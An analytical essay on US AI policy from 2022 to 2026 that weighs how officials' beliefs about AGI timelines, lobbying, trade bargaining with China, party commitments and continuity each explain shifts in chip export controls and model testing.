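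The models of August 2025 needed constant checking, which was good evidence that they were not AGI, and METR's finding about unusable code supported this. Their lack of self-chosen objectives was weaker evidence, because Buchanan had defined AGI by the tasks it could do, and many capable employees also work on tasks that other people choose. We can't infer from either limitation how long it would last.

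Sacks concluded from these limits that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg disputed this, citing a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025 and attributed nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence, and "technological updates" could mean almost anything. Sacks could also be right about unemployment for years and still be wrong about AGI, because employers can be slow to adopt a technology.

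Sacks hedged twice in the post. Near the start he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and at the end he allowed that a few companies might come to dominate once the boom in AI investment was over. With those caveats, the post is a fair description of the AI industry in one week of August 2025. But he overreached by using it to declare a set of forecasts wrong, since they were mostly about later years.

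### Krishnan and "imminent AGI"

Krishnan went further, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post on X. The remark is older than the mid-2026 interview with him that it sometimes appears alongside. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quoted it on September 9, 2025, in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, together with replies about GPT-5, so Krishnan must have posted it in the month or so after that model's release.

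Unlike most of Sacks's post, Krishnan's comment was about when AGI would come. A commentator called Prinz made fun of the evidence in a reply, suggesting that Krishnan had drawn a conclusion about the future of AI from a company's choice of product name. OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to a reasoning model it had released months earlier, or saved it for an unreleased one that had won gold at the international olympiads in mathematics and programming.

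Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found Krishnan's view reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months, or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI had coming. But he argued that governments plan over years, and that nothing about GPT-5 ruled out AGI in three or five years. He compared the sceptics to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a war between great powers is rising, and decides in 1911 that it was a false alarm. His main complaint was that people refuted the claim that AGI was months away and then made policy as if they had ruled it out for decades.

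Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised if companies could build very powerful AI by the end of 2026, a forecast that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had repeated on August 31. But even Gary Marcus, who had just published an essay on the end of the "fever dream" of superintelligence, put AGI only about 8 to 15 years away, and a government that took his estimate seriously would still have a lot to prepare for.

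A disappointing model can also lower the odds of AGI in later years, which is the best answer to Mowshowitz. Most people who expected AGI by 2027 or 2028 expected big jumps in ability first, so when those jumps fail to come, they should push back their whole forecast. Mowshowitz himself lengthened his timelines because he had not seen "very large jumps in capability", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. Many others did the same. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recalled in January 2026 that timelines shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but by the end of the year were longer than when it began (Wiblin 2026).

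Daniel Kokotajlo was among those who pushed back their forecasts. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which companies reach AGI in 2027 and it soon kills everyone. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan noticed the change and was angry because he felt misled.

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) gave the sceptics a better argument than GPT-5 had. AI companies were putting great effort into teaching models particular skills in advance, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every piece of software before they start a job, because they can learn it at work. Patel argued that if AI was about to learn that way, the advance training was pointless, and if it was not, AGI was not imminent. The companies may have been doing what was profitable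 in the meantime, but Patel had identified an ability that AGI would need and that the models of 2025 lacked.

Krishnan could also have argued that policy should depend on the chance of AGI in the next few years, and that this chance had fallen. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it made little practical difference whether someone's middle estimate for AGI was 6 or 15 years away. He would care much more if the chance of AI fully automating its own research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. By the same reasoning, a government could relax somewhat if that chance fell. But Greenblatt thought AGI within ten years was likely enough to justify strong action. A lower chance would also not support Krishnan's phrase "effectively proven wrong", because evidence that AGI by 2028 has become less likely does not show that it will not happen.

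In September 2025, Krishnan told an Axios event that the AI race was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). Market share is a sensible goal if no country will pull decisively ahead by building AGI first, but otherwise it is a distraction from building AGI. Buchanan also thought that using AI well mattered as much as inventing it, but he wanted the US to keep its lead in compute while it learned to use AI well.

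### "Doomers" and their donors

By November 2025 Sacks was arguing about who paid for the warnings. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, described a post in which he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI with a billion dollars, much of it from billionaires connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The article names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

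Such donors have paid for a lot of work on AI safety, but a forecast can be right whoever pays for it. Marcus's charge that AI companies talk up AGI to impress investors doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong either. In a Pew Research Center survey that Struyk cited in June, nearly two in three American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. People hardly need a campaign to make them worry about losing their jobs, but the survey could not show where they got the idea, so it does not refute Sacks.

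Within six months, Sacks had used "doomer" for people who expected mass unemployment, people who expected a takeoff and people who took money from certain donors. Many people fit only one of those descriptions. An economist who fears for clerical jobs, for example, may think superintelligence is nonsense, and GPT-5's poor reception did not address her concern. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sacks had warned that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race with China. Krishnan had made a similar complaint when he called the idea of imminent AGI harmful. Both men were objecting to what the belief might lead governments to do, which is separate from whether it is true.

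### Disagreement inside the administration

Some people close to Trump took AGI more seriously. Goldman notes that Elon Musk had said AGI might arrive as soon as 2025 or 2026. That is a shorter timeline than Buchanan's. Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump and led his cost-cutting drive in the first months of 2025, but he had no formal role in AI policy and left the government before GPT-5 came out, so he probably had little effect on the decisions at issue. Still, his example shows that someone could expect AGI soon without supporting Biden's policies.

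Vance's expectations of AGI are harder to determine. He discussed AI's effects on society with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in a podcast episode released on May 21, 2025 (Metacast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, called Vance's thoughts on AI that month "remarkably good" and said he was "actually thinking about it for real". Marcus wrote that Vance had mentioned *AI 2027* by name. Vance therefore knew the argument for AGI within a couple of years, but neither writer reports that he accepted it.

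Jason Calacanis, who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks, predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with machines before 2030. Mowshowitz said that nothing short of superintelligence could do that so quickly, and wondered whether Sacks or Krishnan would say that GPT-5 had disproved the prediction.

Other disputes had nothing to do with timelines. Trump had called for federal rules that would override state AI laws. Dean Ball left his White House job on AI policy in August 2025. In an exit interview quoted by Transformer, he said it was "complete insanity" for companies to expect such rules, along with protection from lawsuits, in return for publishing a few documents about their models. He also said his impression was that people who worried about catastrophe had often been "useful idiots" for Biden officials with a political agenda for AI.

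The same month, Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. White House technology staff had reportedly not vetted the plan, and Transformer relayed reports that some officials were considering resigning over it. If the staff did not vet it, Trump made at least one major decision on chips without the advisers whose beliefs might have explained it.

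### The claims in December 2026

Sacks's point about competition has held up best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have public models at or near the frontier, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. But companies do not release everything they build, so one company could have an ability that alarmed the government even though scores on public tests were close. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that in 2026 the White House opposed a plan to expand access to Anthropic's Mythos from about 50 companies to 120 because the model was so good at finding ways into computer systems.

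Sacks's case against a takeoff has held up less well. He was right that none was under way in August 2025, but that was a poor guide to the next sixteen months. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, which has begun to speed up the development of new models. No company has yet left the others behind as a result.

His picture of models that need a person at every step is out of date, since AI agents now do long programming jobs on their own or in large teams. People still set the goals, though, and have to check many of the results. The claim about jobs is harder to judge from what AI can do, because so much depends on how fast employers adopt it.

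Krishnan was right if by "imminent" he meant within about a year, since AGI has still not arrived. But if he meant within the few years that matter to a government, he was wrong to say that anyone had disproved the claim that AGI was imminent.

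## Competing explanations of the policy change, and what each predicts

Ben Buchanan expected AGI within a few years and helped to restrict chip sales. Sriram Krishnan called that expectation wrong and wanted most of the world to run on American chips. This difference in beliefs may explain the change in policy, but other explanations fit the same facts. Chipmakers may have persuaded Trump. He and his party might have made the same changes whatever officials expected of AGI. Or the policy may have changed less than either side admits. More than one of these explanations can be true, and chip policy may have a different explanation from model testing.

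### New advisers with new beliefs

The beliefs account explains officials' policies by what they think is at stake. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a critic of the idea of an AI race, described a common Washington view that whoever builds AGI first will have it improve itself and will win. He used AGI to mean AI as smart as an average person and able to replace people in white-collar jobs. An official who held this view would accept a lot of lost chip sales to delay China by even a few years, because the delay might settle the contest for good. The official would also want to test each new model, because the next one might be dangerous.

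An official who expects no such moment sees an ordinary technology market, in which every chip the US refuses to sell is an opening for a Chinese competitor. Krishnan told Axios that in the AI race "the metric is market share". In MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, David Sacks said that if American technology made up, say, 80% of the world's compute in five years, that would be winning.

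Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that a blockade on the best chips made sense if superintelligence was imminent, that this thinking led to the 2023 chip controls and the Diffusion rule, and that the case for them is much weaker if superintelligence is far off. It defends looser controls on the ground that AI progress had reached a plateau. That premise was wrong, but officials who believed it could still have acted on it. Transformer likewise argues that the case for keeping chips from China weakens once officials stop thinking of AGI as the end of the race. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) expects that if AI stagnated for long enough, analysts would also ask less about AGI timelines and more about innovation and competitiveness.

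The account fits the first chip controls less well. Brookings cites Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry and traces the 2022 controls to a judgement at the National Security Council that better chips would mean better AI. A person could believe this without expecting AGI. Brookings dates the talk of superintelligence to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls came out.

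The beliefs account may need to include how dangerous officials thought AI was, as well as when they expected AGI. An April 2025 essay in UnHerd divided the officials and advisers who feared Chinese superintelligence into those who wanted to speed America up and those who wanted to slow China down. It argued that the more dangerous they thought advanced AI was in itself, the more they leaned towards slowing China down. If that is right, two officials with identical AGI timelines could want opposite policies.

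### Lobbying and trade talks

One possible explanation is that commercial interests and bargaining with China drive chip policy, and that officials' views on AGI have little effect on it. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Trump wants concessions from China that allowing those sales might help him get.

Many people have argued for the lobbying half of this account. A New York Times report, summarised in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, describes how Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown*, reported that the White House had shelved new limits on a chip made for China after Huang attended a $1-million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. The White House nevertheless imposed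 limits within days. Zvi Mowshowitz accused Sacks of repeating Nvidia's talking points "almost verbatim".

Transformer adds that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and several other technology companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised a record $239 million. It also traces his advisers' business ties. Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and services to AI developers.

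But Biden's policy also had backers with something to gain. Anthropic's chief executive called for tighter chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded two of the think tanks that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's approach. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder. Since companies lobbied on both sides, the interests account has to explain why Nvidia's side did better after January 2025. Perhaps the new officials already agreed with Nvidia, in which case their beliefs would be part of the explanation.

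Fewer people have argued that trade talks explain the change. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* introduces an essay on how the US has been easing its own economic threats to persuade rivals not to cripple vital parts of the American economy. Chip controls are one such threat. China has strong ones too, and Jake Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that it recently used rare-earth magnets as a weapon against the US. If the US is using chip controls to bargain for magnets, we would expect it to loosen them when talks go well and tighten them when talks break down, whatever anyone thinks about AGI.

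### The president and his party

Trump might have changed AI policy whoever advised him. Nobody prominent seems to have argued this in full, but several writers have made parts of the argument. In the week of the November 2024 election, R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024) predicted a focus on countering China and a retreat from what it called Biden's "regulatory excesses". Trump did not name Sacks as his AI adviser until December, so an outsider could predict much of the change before anyone knew who would advise him.

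Biden's policies were also easy to reverse. Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance* pointed out that Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI, so Biden had relied on executive powers that a successor would inherit. *The Big AI State* (Chen 2026) describes the deregulation of technology companies as a particularly clear part of a wider drive to dismantle the administrative state. If an administration is cutting rules across the government, its cuts to AI rules need no special explanation.

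The Information describes Trump signing an order on January 23, 2025 that carried out his promise of light regulation. He turned to Sacks and asked whether it would take the country to the forefront, and Sacks said "absolutely". The scene suggests that Trump had already made up his mind and that Sacks agreed. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks later attributed the policy to "President Trump's pro-innovation, pro-infrastructure, pro-energy and pro-export vision". But presidential advisers almost always credit the president, so the remark is weak evidence.

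Chip sales to China are hard to explain on this account. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that controls on them began in Trump's first term and seemed to suit his "America First" agenda. R Street also expected him to be tough on China. Someone who knew only the party's platform and the president's record would have predicted the end of Biden's executive order, but not easier chip sales to Beijing. A defender of this account could add that Trump likes deals, but then the explanation is largely about bargaining.

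Not every conservative wanted to abolish safeguards. Kara Frederick, who had run technology policy at the Heritage Foundation and later became a special assistant to Trump, said in 2024 that a "Wild West" approach had not worked in other areas of technology. She also thought the term "AI safety" had been poisoned. A party that shared her views might keep an office that tests AI models but rename it.

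### Less change than it looks

A fourth group of writers questions whether policy changed much. The AI Now Institute, a critic of both administrations, calls the government the "chief enabler" of American AI companies and says its tools include investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate. FPRI's *Technology Policy Biden vs Trump* (2024), written before the election, found "substantial and surprising overlap" between Biden's policies and those of Trump's first term, and noted that Biden had often built on policies Trump began, including export controls.

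Others made the same point after Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Diplomat (2025) saw continuity in the use of industrial policy to support AI, and Whitford (2025) saw it in the plan's provisions for studying and testing advanced models, despite Trump's attacks on Biden's "crazy rules". Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* called the plan a notable shift but also listed priorities it shared with Biden's order. In a brief published by Data & Society (2026), Chen describes the deregulation but concludes that it is not the main story. He describes a government intervening heavily to help the industry, for example by buying stakes in companies and reducing the risk of building data centres.

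Officials from the two administrations sometimes sound alike, too. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the world to run on American AI and chips, and that this meant "diffusion", the word Sacks used for his own approach. Sullivan thought the Action Plan reflected a bipartisan consensus on several important points, and noted that Trump had not discarded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. Sacks said "I consider myself to be a China hawk" in Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

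They agreed on the goal but disagreed on the means. Sullivan wanted to cap the number of chips sold to the Gulf states and keep the most advanced training in the US. He also complained that the administration's decisions on chips for China contradicted its own plan. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, Sullivan called it "nuts". People who think compute will decide a contest with China will see a reversal of policy, while those who mainly worry about workers, or about the harm AI already does, may still see two ways of helping the same companies.

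### How to test a cause in a single case

The change of administration in January 2025 happened only once, so researchers can't test explanations of the policy change by comparing many cases. Political scientists study single cases like this by process tracing. They follow the case step by step and ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true, and how likely if it were false.

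Suppose a restaurant hires a new chef in March, and by May most of the menu is fish. The chef's taste can't explain the change if the owner ordered the new menus in February, before meeting the chef. Checking the order of events in this way is a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain possible. Passing proves little, since the chef would also have arrived before the change if a fall in the price of fish in April had caused it.

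An email from the owner saying "I wanted to keep the steaks, but the chef talked me out of it" would be a "smoking gun", evidence that comes close to proving the explanation. Not finding one would hardly count against the explanation, because few owners write such emails. Gossip that the chef loves the sea is only a "straw in the wind", or weak evidence.

To illustrate with invented numbers, there might be a 20% chance of finding that email if the chef was the cause, and a 1% chance if he was not. Finding it would then multiply the odds that he was the cause by 20, while not finding it would lower them by only about a fifth. The hoop test works the other way round. If the chef must have arrived first to be the cause, and had a 50% chance of arriving first even if he was not, passing the test only doubles the odds, but failing it reduces them to zero.

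The version of these tests in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) includes a rarer kind, the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. In practice, most evidence is weaker than the labels suggest. Mahoney warns that when researchers seriously doubt the facts, hoop tests and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests.

Explanations based on beliefs are especially hard to test. In a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs writes that an investigator has to show that the people who decided held the belief, that it affected what they chose, and that it did not simply follow from their interests. The last is the hardest to show, because leaders pick advisers who already agree with them. If Trump already wanted to deregulate AI and chose Sacks for that reason, Sacks's beliefs could be sincere, come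 before the decision and match it perfectly without having caused it.

### Why statements are weak evidence of belief

Most of the evidence about what these officials thought of AGI comes from speeches, posts and interviews. Politicians seldom admit to acting for a donor or for votes, and nearly always offer a reason that sounds good for the country. As Jacobs points out, anyone who takes such reasons at face value will find ideas behind almost every decision. This evidence therefore makes the beliefs account look better supported than it is. Memoirs and later interviews have the same problem, because former officials have reputations to protect.

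*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, argues that defence contractors and the offices that buy weapons gain from warning that China or Russia might win the AGI race. Both papers criticise people who promote AGI, but sceptics deserve the same suspicion, because a chipmaker that wants to sell to China gains if officials think AGI is far away.

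Lindsay also borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of "bullshit", in which a speaker tries to persuade without caring whether what they say is true. An official who talks about AGI in this way may have no belief about it to conceal.

A statement made after a decision may be a justification for it. Sacks and Krishnan made their clearest attacks on the idea that AGI is imminent months after the administration rescinded the Diffusion rule. They may have held those views all along, adopted them because they made the policy look wise, or first used them to defend the policy and later come to believe them. The posts would read the same in each case. Mowshowitz could not tell which was true either. He hoped Krishnan was engaging in rhetoric, because he found it hard to see how someone so close to the subject could be sincerely mistaken.

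Buchanan's forecast, which he made publicly only after leaving office, has the same weakness. Jacobs argues that private discussions are usually more revealing, because officials who are trying to reach a good decision together have less reason to pose. Some officials will use whatever argument wins even in private, but a few memos from early 2025 would still be better evidence than a year of posts on X.

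A view is also more likely to be sincere if the speaker keeps expressing it after it stops being useful to them. Axios reported in July 2026 that Sacks, who was no longer czar, was still arguing that regulation would make the US lose the AI race. That suggests he meant it, though he still co-chaired the president's science council, so he still had reasons to say it. His argument also doesn't show when he expected AGI.

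The details of a policy can be more informative than the speeches about it. If officials want market share, we would expect them to make American chips easy to buy. According to Brookings, the terms for selling the better chip to China included paying the US government 25% of the price. That payment raises money but doesn't increase market share, so officials probably had more than one motive.

### Where the predictions differ

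| Account | Order of events | Officials who disagree about AGI | If advisers leave | If AI suddenly improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Views on AGI come before decisions | Want different policies, even within one party | Policy moves towards their successors' views | Stricter chip controls and more testing |
| Interests and bargaining | Decisions follow lobbying and turns in trade talks | Take sides by their ties to industry or their role in the talks | Little changes while the same companies and bargains remain | Mild rules that leading companies can accept; chip sales go on |
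| Party and president | Commitments come before Trump picks his advisers | Follow the president | Little changes | Little changes unless Trump or his voters change their minds |
| Continuity | The main policies are older than 2025 | Support much the same measures | Little changes | Either party would react in a similar way |

Sullivan is a difficult case for the beliefs account because he was unsure whether AGI was near, yet defended strict chip controls on China. His main reason was that advanced chips help build military and intelligence power, so the US should not supply them to its most serious competitor. That argument holds even if AGI never arrives. A defender of the beliefs account can reply that a serious chance of AGI was enough to act on, and Sullivan did plan for one. But this version of the account predicts less, because many sceptics also allow for some chance of AGI. The disagreement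 would then be about how large a risk justifies giving up sales, which does not depend on when officials expect AGI.

The departure of advisers should be the most useful test, since only the beliefs account predicts that much will change when they leave. Jacobs describes a historical parallel from the work of the political scientist Margaret Weir. Economists who followed John Maynard Keynes entered the US government quickly in the 1930s, but they served at the president's pleasure and never gained a secure position, and the government applied their policies inconsistently. In Britain they arrived later, took permanent posts in the Treasury and dominated economic policy for about thirty years. White House advisers on AI are in the same position as the American Keynesians, so if their beliefs drove policy, that policy should be fragile once they leave.

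The results of this test would be hard to interpret. Axios judged that Sacks kept his influence after giving up his title. His and Krishnan's departures also came in the same year as the alarm over Mythos, so the new model could be the reason for any policy change that followed. And a successor who agreed with Sacks would leave policy the same, even if officials' beliefs mattered a great deal.

The response to a jump in capability is similarly hard to interpret. Mythos frightened officials because it was so good at breaking into computers. They could react to that danger without changing their minds about AGI, so new rules on hacking tools would not show that their timelines had changed. The interests account is also compatible with some new rules. UnHerd predicted in April 2025 that once the national security risks became clear, the people who wanted fast, unregulated AI would start calling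 for guardrails, but only superficial ones. To tell a change of belief from a concession to public alarm, one would have to see whether the new rules placed a real burden on the companies.

The party account is the easiest to protect from contrary evidence, because whether Trump deregulates or later regulates, one can say he wanted to. It can be tested only against evidence of his preferences that predates the decision being explained.

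## Chip sales to China: the reasons given and the decisions taken

Under Biden, each new rule on chip sales to China was stricter than the one before. Under Trump, the government has tightened the controls twice and loosened them twice, and one of those reversals took only three months. Officials' views of AGI did not visibly change that often, so those views can only partly explain the decisions.

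### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

The United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in advanced chips, while allowing sales of older ones. In a speech on September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan called this a "sliding scale" and said it no longer suited the times. He argued that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" because so many other technologies depended on advanced chips. He made no forecast of AGI. But under the new policy, a chip might never become safe to sell, even after Americans had something better.

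BIS issued the first controls three weeks later, on October 7. They required a licence to sell China any chip that reached two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The speed measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, could do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,992 (624 × 8), just over the limit of 4,800. Its data link ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the second limit. The rule also restricted chipmaking machines and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS said that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning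 and to abuse human rights.

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing down the data link. Within weeks it was offering China the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the limit on data links and added one on performance density (TPP divided by chip area). This stopped companies from replacing one banned chip with several smaller ones. The new rules also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to keep China from getting chips that could fuel breakthroughs in AI and in computers critical to its military. Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk that if he could do it again, he would use the 2023 measure from the start.

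Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the next restriction began. It calculated slowly but had very fast memory, which made it better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

The third major rule came on December 2, 2024, and covered high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor to supply data faster. Two South Korean companies and one American company made nearly all of it, and Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, needed it to build competitive AI chips. Raimondo said the rule would hinder China from domestically producing technology that threatened American security. The rule did not cover memory already built into a permitted chip, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

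Buchanan thought the memory rule came too late. He would also have considered a near-total ban on chipmaking machines, using a legal power over foreign goods made with American technology, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, mentioned a chart showing exports of such machines to China doubling after the controls began. In some cases BIS had listed one factory but not the one across the street.

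### Whether the controls depended on AGI

Buchanan's claim that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" rests on the uses that officials cited at the time, nuclear weapons work and code-breaking. He was probably right that these uses were enough to justify the controls, but that doesn't show they were why officials acted.

His account of how the policy began suggests that AI mattered more, because scaling laws and GPT-3 had convinced him of the importance of compute, rather than anything to do with nuclear weapons. He was also careful to describe the controls differently from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He called the Act "not an AGI-focused policy at all", but said only that the controls did not need AGI to make sense.

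The design of the 2022 rule supports both reasons. Simulations of nuclear weapons mostly use 64-bit numbers, because small errors add up. The A100 has a TPP of about 1,250 on 64-bit numbers, far below the limit. It exceeds the limit on the shorter numbers that AI models can use, so whoever set the threshold had AI in mind. But the rule also covered components for Chinese supercomputers, and it defined a supercomputer partly by its speed on 64-bit numbers, which fits the official concern about nuclear weapons.

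Officials who did not share the small group's view of AI also had to agree to the rule, and they could accept a military justification without accepting any forecast about AI. Buchanan thought it fair that the group had to fight for a policy that cut off a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from one of its largest markets.

The group most likely acted because it thought compute would decide who had the best AI, and that AI would matter greatly to national power. Some of its members may also have expected AGI soon, but the controls did not depend on that expectation. If so, scepticism about AGI alone would not have made Trump's advisers abandon the controls. They would also have had to doubt that a lead in compute was worth the lost sales.

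### The H20 and the argument for dependence

Trump's government began by tightening the controls. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that its H20 chip now needed a licence for export to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. On July 14 the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and on August 11 Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from the sales. He said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated it down to 15%.

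Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales on television in July. He said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping back the best ones. David Sacks argued that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, and that Huawei could use the profits to improve its chips and sell them worldwide. He had already defined winning on his podcast as a world that "consolidates around the American tech stack", Axios reported in June. Huang called the controls "a failure" that had only given China more reason to develop its own industry.

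The argument depends on software as well as chips. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei's equivalent means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Few Chinese developers will do that while they can buy Nvidia chips. Without those chips, they have to use Huawei's software, find its faults and help fix them, and in a few years it may be good enough to sell abroad. A seller who wants to prevent this has to offer a chip better than Huawei's but not good enough for China to catch up in AI.

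This argument does not require doubt about AGI, and Buchanan had shared part of the worry behind it in 2020. But dependence takes years to build, and someone who expects AGI within three years would care much more about how much compute China has during those years. The argument is therefore more persuasive to people who expect AGI to take longer.

Critics replied that this argument depends on each American chip replacing a Chinese one. Huawei could not make nearly enough chips to meet demand, so Chinese companies would buy everything it made and use H20s as well. In that case the sales would increase China's compute and do little to hold Huawei back. The H20 was also more useful than its calculating speed suggested. Its fast memory suited reasoning models, which produce long chains of text before they answer and so need a lot of compute after training.

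The Chinese government could also reject chips that the US allowed Nvidia to sell. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter.

### Testing the four accounts on the H20 reversal

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 3 | Trump dismisses several National Security Council staff, including David Feith, its senior director for technology |
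| April 4 | China starts requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them |
| April 9 | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence |
| May 12 | The US and China announce a tariff truce after talks in Geneva |
| May 23 | The White House puts more than 100 NSC staff on leave |
| June 10 | Talks in London produce an outline deal to restart magnet exports |
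| July 10 | Huang meets Trump |
| July 14 | Nvidia announces that H20 sales will resume |
| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 9 | Sacks argues on X that a rapid takeoff is not happening |
| August 11 | Trump confirms the 15% share |

If beliefs about AGI caused the reversal, either the people in charge changed their minds between April and July or people with other beliefs gained influence. There is no sign that anyone changed their mind, and GPT-5, which gave the sceptics some of their best evidence, came out more than three weeks after Nvidia's announcement. Sacks had described winning in terms of market share before July, so the timing is consistent with beliefs having caused the reversal. But he was already AI czar in April, when the government imposed the ban.

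A shift of influence is more plausible. Feith favoured strict controls on technology for China, and his dismissal followed a meeting at which the activist Laura Loomer accused NSC staff of disloyalty to Trump. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Loomer had also got the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency fired. But Feith lost his job six days before the government restricted the H20, so his departure cannot have led directly to looser controls. The timing of the larger staff cuts in May fits better. They came between the ban and its reversal, and left fewer people in the White House to argue for keeping the ban. Even then, expectations of AGI would explain only part of the change, because not everyone who favoured the controls expected AGI soon.

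The dates of these decisions match the trade talks much more closely. The government restricted the H20 while both countries were raising tariffs, and lifted the restriction a month after the outline deal on magnets. American carmakers needed those magnets, and a shortage forced Ford to stop work at a factory in May. Axios wrote in June that Beijing held "all the leverage" on rare earths.

Officials also acknowledged the connection. Lutnick said in July that the government had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "negotiating chip". These statements are close to conclusive evidence. The US had for years maintained that its export controls protected national security and were not for trading, so officials had some reason to hide such a bargain. But they also had a reason to exaggerate it, because a concession looks better if the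 country seems to have gained something in return.

Nvidia's lobbying alone explains less. Huang attended the expensive dinner at Trump's Florida club shortly before the April restriction, and the government imposed it anyway. He met Trump again four days before Nvidia announced the reversal, by which time the talks had made a concession on chips useful. His access may have determined which concession Trump made. It may also explain the 15% share, which raises money for the government but does nothing to make Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

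The party account predicts the ban better than the reversal, given Trump's first-term record on China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected when Trump let the sales resume. Trump's personal liking for deals would explain the reversal, but that is the bargaining explanation again.

The continuity account explains the H20 decision better than one might expect. Nvidia could still sell the chip to China without a licence when Biden left office, so lifting the ban largely restored his policy, with a charge added. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Trump abandoned the earlier chip controls. But continuity cannot explain why the government banned the chip in April and allowed it again in July.

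Trade bargaining best explains when the reversal happened. Beliefs about AGI may help explain why officials were willing to bargain with the H20, since an official who expected AGI in three years would have been more reluctant to trade compute for magnets. But even that official might have agreed when car factories were running short of magnets.

### The H200 and Beijing's response

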